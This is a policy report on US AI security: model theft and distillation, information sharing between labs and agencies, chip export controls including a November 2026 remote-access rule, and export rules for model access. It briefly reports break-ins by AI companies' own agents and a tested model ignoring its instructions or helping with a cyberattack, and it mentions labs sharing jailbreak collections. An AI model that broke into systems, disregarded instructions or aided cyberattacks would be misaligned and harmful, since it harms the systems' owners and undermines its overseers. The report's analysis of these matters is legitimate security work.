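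On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor could make a real difference if it tested defences against theft and published its findings. But the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so a company under competitive pressure could abandon it, as Anthropic abandoned its pledge.

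No public figure shows how much the government spends on protecting AI laboratories.

### Should security standards be mandatory?

The main argument for mandatory standards is that labs spend too little on security when left to themselves, partly because a careful lab falls behind its competitors. Anthropic's account of why it dropped its pledge supports this argument. The company says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to oversee all frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough.

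Arnold wants stricter rules for riskier models. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to disclose safety evaluations and keep their weights and new methods secret. High-risk models would need government-audited data centres, staff with security clearances, and a classification system that treats models and the methods for building them as state secrets. The government would help pay. Arnold argues that it must start early because secure buildings and supply chains take years to set up. He adds that prosecutions like Ding's come only after thieves have gained access, and that the aim should be to prevent the theft.

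Opponents reply that companies already want to avoid both disasters and Chinese domination, so they will protect themselves without costly rules. Anthropic's decision to stop most feature development to work on security partly supports this argument. But its main security standard still doesn't cover attacks by states, and a company that wants to prevent theft may not be able to afford the security it needs.

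A better objection is that regulators don't yet know what to require. Even the SL5 draft leaves important requirements open. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, and a law that copied such a list could force companies to pay for outdated defences. Arnold's clearances and secrecy rules would also make it harder to hire foreign researchers. A domestic rule would slow American laboratories without slowing Chinese ones.

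These problems are much less serious for a minimum standard based on controls that laboratories already use, such as two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. A regulator could require independent testers to try to defeat these controls. Such a standard wouldn't stop a top-priority Chinese operation, but it would improve security at the weakest laboratory, which matters because a thief may need to steal from only one. The government could require more as chips and buildings that meet the higher standards become available.

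Strict rules could also do harm by keeping useful models from the people who defend computer systems. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models what happens when a developer restricts a model and other groups look for substitutes. Each group has a rate λ, and its chance of having found a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). The baseline rates, which aren't estimated from real data, are 0.95 for skilled adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. At those rates, 61 percent of the adversaries and 50 percent of the defenders would have a substitute after a year, so the restriction would delay the defenders more. Releasing the model isn't necessarily better, because release would also help less skilled criminals.

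The adversaries' rate is the sum of the rates for separate routes, including theft, distillation and building their own model. If theft made up 0.30 of the 0.95, a security standard that stopped it would leave a rate of 0.65, and the adversaries' chance after a year would fall to 48 percent, just below the defenders'. This calculation therefore supports rules that make weights harder to steal while letting defenders use the AI model. SL5 as drafted would make theft harder, but it would not let defenders use the model because it rules out public access.

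## What may labs and governments tell each other, and what must they keep back?

A lab that catches someone distilling its model learns things other labs need to know, such as the IP addresses and payment details behind the accounts. It also has methods and weaknesses it wants to keep secret. American policy has to serve both needs. Some rules help companies and agencies exchange warnings, while others limit who may learn how the technology works.

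### What Washington promised to share

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, told federal agencies in a memorandum (NSTM-4) that foreign entities, mainly based in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. He alleged that they use tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and use jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) to expose proprietary information.

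According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum commits the administration to telling American AI companies about distillation attempts, including who is behind them and how they work, and to helping the companies coordinate with each other. The administration will also develop best practices with them and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. These commitments don't change what a company may legally share. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think tank policy memo, says the White House should add specific accountability mechanisms and deal with distillers' access to advanced chips.

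NSTM-4 is about distillation, but a second memorandum, NSPM-11, issued in June, also covers theft. It directs the defence secretary, the director of the NSA and other officials to work with companies on protocols to keep advanced models from being stolen, copied or compromised (Government Executive, 2026).

A House committee approved a related bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, the day before NSTM-4 came out. The bill would create a voluntary, confidential channel for companies to report attacks to the government. Unlike the memorandum, it doesn't address information sharing between companies.

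### The channels that exist

Competing laboratories exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that the six members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, meaning attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

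Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. They may use a competitor's warning to improve their detection of attackers, for example, but not to make a better product. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about distillation.

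The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them protect their models. The Forum doesn't say how many warnings members shared or how many attacks those warnings stopped, so outsiders can't judge how much the sharing helps. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. Until it does, a distiller blocked by all six members can move to a developer outside the group, such as xAI.

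The government's own information-sharing centre has made little progress. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), through which companies and agencies would exchange warnings about AI security, and assigned it to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber office. In February 2026 a senior CISA official, Nick Andersen, called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The centre doesn't appear to have opened by early December. A private association launched a separate body with the same name in Florida in October 2025.

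Other federal channels cover parts of the problem. The NSA's AI Security Center publishes advice, including the guidance on protecting AI data described in HSToday's *NSA’s AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices*. The NSA may also know from its own spying who is behind an attack.

Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run by the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department. It collects software flaws that AI models have found, checks them and passes them on for repair. This helps the companies whose software has the flaws, but Gold Eagle isn't designed for warnings about those who distill or steal models.

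The White House's AI task force does not include CISA, the agency with the most experience of sharing warnings with private companies, according to Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with the operators of essential services. On 12 November the task force heard about progress towards national rules on how AI developers should report safety incidents and exchange cybersecurity warnings, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

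### The law that protects a warning

Most of these exchanges depend on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act limits lawsuits over shared warnings, shields those warnings from public-records requests and preserves legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. It also exempts competitors from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat information for defensive purposes.

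The cyber information-sharing law has lapsed twice, during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress then extended it to 30 September, and later to 11 December. Industry groups want it renewed until 2035, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on free speech. On 3 December, Senate leaders were still negotiating the next funding bill, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026). Companies can't build a permanent sharing system with much confidence while Congress renews the law for only a few months at a time.

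Even while in force, the law may not cover every case of distillation. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Distillers who use stolen payment cards or false identities do more than that, but a company's lawyers might hesitate to approve sharing information about a customer who only bought access and trained a model on the answers.

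### One warning, step by step

Suppose a distiller keeps 80 accounts at each of three labs, all opened with similar payment details, and each lab investigates only groups of 100 or more accounts. None would investigate, although together they host 240 suspicious accounts. Now suppose an engineer at one lab happens to notice that its 80 accounts are sending nearly identical programming tasks.

The laboratory can close the accounts immediately, but before it warns anyone else, it has to decide what to remove. The 2015 law requires it to take out personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat, such as an honest customer's name and conversations. It could share the internet addresses, payment patterns and repeated prompts. Its lawyers would also remove prices and sales figures, and its security staff might leave out how they found the accounts, in case the method leaked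 to the distiller.

| Who receives the warning | What they can do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Other Forum members | Find and close matching accounts | Doubts about antitrust law |
| Cloud companies | Cut off servers the distiller rents | Customer privacy and contracts |
| CISA and the FBI | Warn other targets; the FBI can investigate | The distiller may be abroad |
| NSA | Compare the addresses with foreign intelligence | Its findings may be classified |
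| Commerce Department | Propose a company for the Entity List | Needs evidence of who is responsible; relations with Beijing |

The other labs can act fastest because they only need to search their own records. The government is slower, but it can identify the company behind the accounts and punish it. A good system would therefore send the technical details to the other labs within hours and let government agencies work on identifying the company afterwards.

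### Why companies and agencies hold back

Antitrust law makes competitors wary of talking to each other. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said antitrust law shouldn't prevent legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. But FDD (2026) notes that their statement left an exception for information that could reveal business details or affect prices. According to Just Security, narrow exchanges about distillation would probably be legal, but companies would need to assess them case by case, which slows sharing.

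The agencies withdrew their broader guidance on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began consulting on a replacement in February 2026. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* recommends a new joint statement on AI security, followed by legal protection. This recommendation seems right for technical warnings, which do little to help companies fix prices. An agreement among laboratories to refuse the same customers would deserve more scrutiny, because it could also shut out a legitimate competitor.

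Classification mostly obstructs warnings from the government to labs. If the NSA traces an address to a Chinese company, saying so might reveal how it found out. It can tell a few lab employees who have security clearances, but they may be unable to tell their colleagues why an account should be closed. It can also publish a version without the sensitive details, as the agencies did with their September advisory on distillation. The advisory came more than four months after the government promised in NSTM-4 to share information, though the agencies may have warned companies privately before then.

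A warning can also embarrass the company that sends it by revealing a failed defence, which a regulator, customer or competitor could use against the company. The Forum says sharing soon loses its value if participants fear this, and it wants voluntary warnings kept separate from compulsory incident reports. This would encourage candour, but serious incidents still need compulsory reports. According to CNA, AI companies disclosed some of this year's break-ins by their own agents weeks or months late, and some only after independent researchers found them.

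### Which employees may know a secret

Labs protect unpublished methods mainly by vetting staff and dividing projects into compartments, so that people learn only what their work requires. The draft SL5 standard would add formal staff tiers, with stricter checks at each level. Export law can also restrict foreign employees, because showing them controlled technology can count as an export.

Strict limits on Chinese employees would hurt American AI research, which relies heavily on researchers from China. The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, from the American think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Most such researchers seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed up 100 leading Chinese researchers who had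 worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025.

Suspicion could drive away some researchers of Chinese descent. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities after the "China Initiative" prosecutions. Seventy-two percent said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. The survey covered all sciences, not just AI, and many who think about leaving may never do so. But a researcher who does move to China takes their knowledge with them, which is the loss the restrictions are supposed to prevent.

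A simple calculation with invented figures suggests that limiting a secret to small groups protects it better than excluding people by background. Suppose 200 people know a method, 76 of them educated in China, and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87 percent. The last column of the table shows the results if employees educated in China are three times as likely to leak, perhaps because Beijing can put pressure on their relatives.

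| Who knows the method | Chance of a leak, equal risk | Chance of a leak, unequal risk |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people, 76 educated in China | 87% | 97% |
| Only the 124 educated elsewhere | 71% | 71% |
| 20 people, 8 educated in China | 18% | 31% |

Excluding everyone educated in China removes 38 percent of the project's staff and still leaves a 71 percent chance of a leak. Limiting access to 20 people makes a leak much less likely, even if some of them pose a greater risk than others. The calculation doesn't include hacking, and a laboratory can't limit every method to 20 people, because researchers need to know about each other's work to build on it and find mistakes. But it could limit the few most important secrets this way and vet those 20 people individually.

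### What secrecy costs outsiders

Labs also protect methods by publishing less. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Lohn estimates the American lead over China at about six months, so the delay could matter if nobody rediscovers the method first. The delay would also keep the method from American competitors, which may have been its main purpose.

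A delay protects much less if outsiders can recover the method from the product, as the Shanghai team partly did with o1's hidden reasoning.

Less publication also makes safety research harder. Outside researchers can't reproduce a result without the method, and they can't see a model's reasoning when a company hides it to prevent distillation. The Forum's members have used shared information to build tests for dangerous biological and cyber requests, but the Forum considers some of its material too sensitive to release. It makes sense to withhold a list of working jailbreaks, but withholding material leaves independent researchers with less to study than the companies they are meant to check.

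Government testers could fill part of this gap, because companies can show them things they wouldn't publish. But CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear this could lead CAISI to soften its findings.

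Keeping secrets from China would be a weak reason for the centre to stop publishing most safety results, and the Associated Press doesn't say that this was its reason. A report that a model ignored its instructions or helped with a cyberattack needn't explain how the developer trained the model. The centre could publish how often the behaviour happened and withhold the prompts that caused it.

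## How do controls on AI chips work, and where do they leak?

Chips are the easiest of the four assets to control because they are expensive, come from very few companies, and are physical objects that can't be copied from one country to another as model weights can. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. A government with influence over these three companies can therefore influence most of the world's supply.

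Chips are also small, which helps smugglers. The newest American rule begins to apply at about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That many chips fill 95 servers, which would fit in one or two shipping containers.

American rules rank chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. TPP does not include how fast a chip reads its memory or exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia took this into account when designing chips for China.

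### From the 2022 rule to the H200

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips and the computers that contain them, according to the bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). At first, a chip needed a licence only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections on two of its chips and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800.

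In October 2023, BIS replaced its connection-speed test with a performance-density test (TPP divided by the chip's area). It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries because Chinese buyers had been routing chips through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed under the new limits with a TPP of about 2,370, less than a sixth of the H100's. This made it weak for training. But it could read its memory faster than an H100, and a chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory when a model generates an answer, so the H20 was still good for inference.

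In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. Eighteen allies could have bought unlimited chips, while BIS would have denied licences by default for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country would have had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s. The rule also covered the weights of some closed models. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

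The same administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, with no grace period for orders already placed. The chip had no other buyers, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). By July, Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences (Liberal.gr's *Ο CEO της Nvidia πούλησε μετοχές άνω των $50 εκατ*, citing CNBC).

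In January 2026, the United States made it easier for China to buy a much stronger chip, the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips going to China with case-by-case review. Among other conditions, the sales must not use up manufacturing capacity needed for American customers, the recipient must have adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

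Few of these chips seem to have reached China. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in April that China had bought none of the newly permitted ones, and in November Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing sales to China in its forecast for the next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). This cautious forecast doesn't rule out small shipments, but it suggests Nvidia didn't expect large ones.

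### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent them. After BIS tightened its rules in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. Data centres there sold computing power to customers in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

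On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to restrict this trade, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, summed across all the chips involved. The rule applies to access by companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. The data centre can be in any foreign country, including a US ally.

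If two sites share work over a network as a single system, BIS counts their chips together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing that system between buildings. For example, if an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s at each of two such sites, each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit, but the total of 15.8 million is above it.

Law firms describe the limit slightly differently. WilmerHale refers to the computing power a centre provides to Chinese and other covered companies, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the power it provides to one such company. An operator with three Chinese customers, each using 300 H100s, would be over the limit on the first reading and well under it on the second.

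The rule also covers indirect customers. If a Singaporean firm rents the chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company, the Chinese company's share counts, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive, the operator must apply for the licence.

Chip suppliers therefore have to find out about their customers' customers. Before shipping, a supplier should obtain the data centre's checks on who its customers are and whether anyone in China or another listed country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. Existing contracts may not give operators the right to ask for this information, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's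 *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out.

The rule also targets smuggling. It now requires a licence for any shipment of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Customers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month which chips it shipped, how many and to whom. The limit on serving Chinese customers still applies to American-owned data centres.

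The limit has its own exemption for recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users of shops and social media. The system must do nothing else, and the exemption excludes anything designed to generate text, images, software or other new content. The supplier must tell BIS which company is using the chips and how much computing power it gets. But the same chips can train a language model, so BIS will depend on operators to notice if a customer changes what it runs.

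Data centres that were already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". According to Legal 500, the rule doesn't specify what happens to an operator whose application is still pending on that date. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect had 30 days to arrive.

BIS will review applications case by case, as it does for H200 sales to China. A Chinese company that wants a thousand H200s therefore faces broadly the same type of review whether it buys them for Shanghai or rents them in Malaysia. BIS could still be much stricter about one than the other, since it hasn't said what it will consider when it reviews data centres.

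### What the limit allows

This table uses *BIS Buys a New Toaster*'s estimates of how many chips it takes to exceed 12,000,000 TPP.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

A cluster of 758 H100s is very small by the standards of AI data centres. Its servers draw about one megawatt, and in 2025 BIS advised exporters to scrutinise data centres above ten megawatts. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s.

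A company could still train a useful model on 757 H100s, the most the limit allows. DeepSeek says the training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. The same run would take about five months on 757 H100s. The company couldn't use the chips for experiments during that time, and frontier models now need far more computing power than V3 did. The rule would therefore make it very hard to train a frontier model on rented chips without a licence, but not a smaller or older kind of model.

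A fixed limit also becomes looser as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, in two years 757 chips will do what about 6,000 do today. BIS would have to lower the limit periodically to keep its effect constant.

Apparently, a Chinese company could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. It would struggle to use them for one large training run because the chips would have to exchange updates constantly, and connecting the sites would make the limit apply to them as a group. But it could use them to serve a finished model to customers or to run many small experiments. BIS would find this hard to detect unless it compared operators' customer lists.

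The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* notes that chips there have never been exported, so the rule's text doesn't prevent a Chinese company from renting them. American officials could monitor such a customer more easily than one in Malaysia, but the gap is odd in a rule meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies.

### Is the rule lawful?

BIS says some of this renting was illegal all along. A 2023 rule requires a licence to ship chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. BIS now reads this to include a data centre abroad if a Chinese company uses more than half of the centre's computing power, and encourages companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable".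 An operator that relied on BIS's earlier advice about selling computing capacity would have a strong complaint if BIS punished it.

BIS may also lack the power to regulate a rental service. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it that power, which suggests it thought it didn't already have it. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it hasn't become law. BIS can reply that the new rule regulates the chips, which are clearly within its powers, based on where they are and how their owners use them. That argument is stronger for a new shipment than for chips that have been in a Malaysian data centre for two years.

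The government seems to have been divided over the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this wording as a sign of disagreement between agencies. BIS must still enforce the rule, which adds work to an agency that was already short of money.

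### Smuggling, subsidiaries and Megaspeed

A smuggler typically orders servers through a company outside China, gives the supplier a plausible address and sends the servers on with false paperwork. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. The department said the owner and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 chips, or about seven times the new limit for rented chips.

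The five-country licence requirement lets BIS examine a buyer before the chips leave, but smugglers can move to a country it doesn't cover. BIS can add countries to the list, and it has threatened import restrictions on those that tolerate evasion. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Power use is a useful check on whether imported chips are still in Malaysia, because chips sent on to China would no longer draw power there.

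BIS's 2023 rule covers a Chinese company's subsidiaries wherever they are, but an Entity List restriction may not. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) calls this gap a loophole. BIS wrote its rule on half-owned companies to close it, but suspended the rule in November 2025 after trade talks with China. The checks required in November should reveal Chinese owners behind a data centre's customers. A company with Chinese investors but a genuine head office in Singapore might still escape the limit, which depends on where a company is headquartered.

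Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, is the best-known example of how hard it can be to tell legal renting from smuggling. It sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. It is also "suspected of diverting" advanced Nvidia chips to China in breach of export controls, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Renting out chips that stay in Malaysia looked lawful to many companies before November, but moving the same chips to China without a licence would have been a clear violation. Public reports establish that Megaspeed rents out chips, but not that it diverted any.

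Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive on 12 November after news reports about his relationships. One of the reported relationships was with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies believed she was passing information to Beijing, according to The Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO*. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Neither Jensen Huang nor Nvidia has named her.

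Nvidia's board said Huang resigned over personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, and it made no finding about chips or secrets. Days earlier, when it opened an internal review, the company said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or its secrets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had asked Huang for a closed-door briefing, and he said he would cooperate with Nvidia's investigation, according to ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*.

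The resignation is therefore weak evidence about smuggling. Even if the intelligence about Alice Huang is right, it wouldn't show where Megaspeed's chips went. Investigators could find out much more by counting the chips in its data centres and comparing their serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records.

### Location verification

Chips could also be used to help verify their own location. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have some form of location verification before export. One method is to time a chip's replies to a trusted server. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and returns. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

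No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip between a server and the chip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 150t kilometres away. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must therefore be within 750 kilometres of it. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, and the chip can't fake a shorter delay. Because ordinary networks are often slow, a longer delay is weak evidence that the chip is far away, so the method needs servers fairly close to the data centres.

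A smuggler could try to extract the key and put it in another machine in Malaysia, so the method depends on chips that resist tampering. The smuggler could also disconnect the chip. BIS would know from the missing replies that something was wrong, but by then the chip might be in China. Foreign customers might also object, since they may suspect that if a chip reports its position to Americans, Americans could also switch it off.

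Location checks would do nothing about renting, because a chip in Malaysia would correctly show up as being in Malaysia even if a Chinese company were renting it. BIS needs customer checks for that, and it could use both. With Megaspeed, for example, it could check whether the chips are where they should be and who uses them.

### Controls on making chips

China could avoid all these rules if it made enough advanced chips itself, so the United States also restricts the equipment for making them. Blocking a machine has a longer-lasting effect than blocking chips because one machine can help make chips for many years. In 2023, BIS extended its controls to equipment for making certain chips below 16 nanometres (a label for a generation of manufacturing technology), apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions. Allies have to take part because they make much of the equipment. Machines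 that China bought before the restrictions can keep working.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (December 2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. A Chinese company that can make processors still needs this memory to build a competitive AI chip. The December rule also added two foreign direct product rules, which apply American controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Squire Patton Boggs says the aim was to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry.

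A Chinese company can also design a chip and have a foreign factory make it. Factories must generally presume that an advanced chip is meant for data centres and needs a licence, and the November 2026 rule gives them fewer ways to show otherwise. The designer's location and ownership now matter more. For example, designers headquartered in Israel, a US partner, can't qualify as "authorized" and may face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

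In June 2026, a House member proposed an amendment stating that the United States should keep updating its controls on chip technology (House Rules Committee, 2026).

### Should American companies sell China weaker chips?

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang made the best-known case for selling AI chips to China. In May 2025 he called export controls "a failure" and said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent since the start of the Biden administration, according to Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*. He argued that the controls had made Chinese chip makers more determined and brought them more government support, and that customers who couldn't get Nvidia's chips would use the second best. He also said China's AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026, and that selling to it would bring jobs and tax revenue to the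 US.

Part of this argument is persuasive, though Nvidia had an obvious interest in making it. A Chinese chip maker with guaranteed customers has the revenue to improve its products, and developers who write software for its chips become less dependent on Nvidia's. Washington would then have less leverage if it later threatened to cut off supplies.

The fall in Nvidia's market share in China is poor evidence that the controls failed, because a rule that stops Nvidia from selling its best chips there will reduce its share even if the rule works perfectly. A more relevant measure is how much computing power Chinese companies have now compared with what they would have had without the controls.

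Allowing chip sales keeps China dependent on American chips only if Chinese companies buy them. Beijing seems to prefer domestic suppliers even when Washington allows sales, so allowing them might do little to slow Huawei and other Chinese chip makers. Beijing could also let its companies buy American chips only until domestic ones are ready.

The financial argument has also weakened. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026, more than twice what Huang had said China's whole AI market would be worth that year. While factories can't make enough chips to meet demand, a chip sold to China may also be one that an American laboratory can't have. The January 2026 rule's condition on manufacturing capacity is meant to prevent this, but BIS would struggle to check what a factory would otherwise have made.

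How weak the chip is matters a great deal. Matching the arithmetic of 1,000 H100s takes about 6,700 H20s, which cost more to house, power and connect. This is a real handicap in training but a much smaller one in inference, because the H20 has fast memory. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of inference, because the model must attempt each task many times. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic, and a Chinese laboratory could use it for almost anything.

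Renting chips to Chinese companies might be a better compromise than selling them. The companies would still pay for American technology and write software for it, but the chips would stay where an operator could record who used them and cut off access. This is a reason to grant some licences under the November rule, with strict reporting, if the same customers would otherwise buy from Huawei or smugglers. However, a model trained on rented chips would remain in China after the contract ended.

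## Can access to an AI model be controlled as an export?

An American laboratory can give foreigners access to a model by sending the weights abroad, letting a foreign employee work with them in the United States, or answering prompts that foreign users send over the internet. Sending weights abroad is an export in the ordinary sense, and letting a foreign employee work with them can also count as one. But for years the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as a service outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In June 2026 the department took the opposite position on two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer.

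The table compares that order with the only general rule on model weights that BIS has issued.

| What the laboratory does | January 2025 rule on large closed models | June 2026 order to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sends weights abroad | Licence needed, with exceptions for allies | Licence needed for every country |
| Lets a foreign employee work with the weights in the United States | No licence for permanent staff of American and allied companies | Licence needed |
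| Answers a foreign user's prompt | No licence | Licence needed |

### The rule on closed weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. According to Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025), exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, and BIS would have refused applications by default. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could have received the weights without a licence if they stored them securely and kept them out of China and other embargoed countries.

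Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a developer can estimate the total in advance:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

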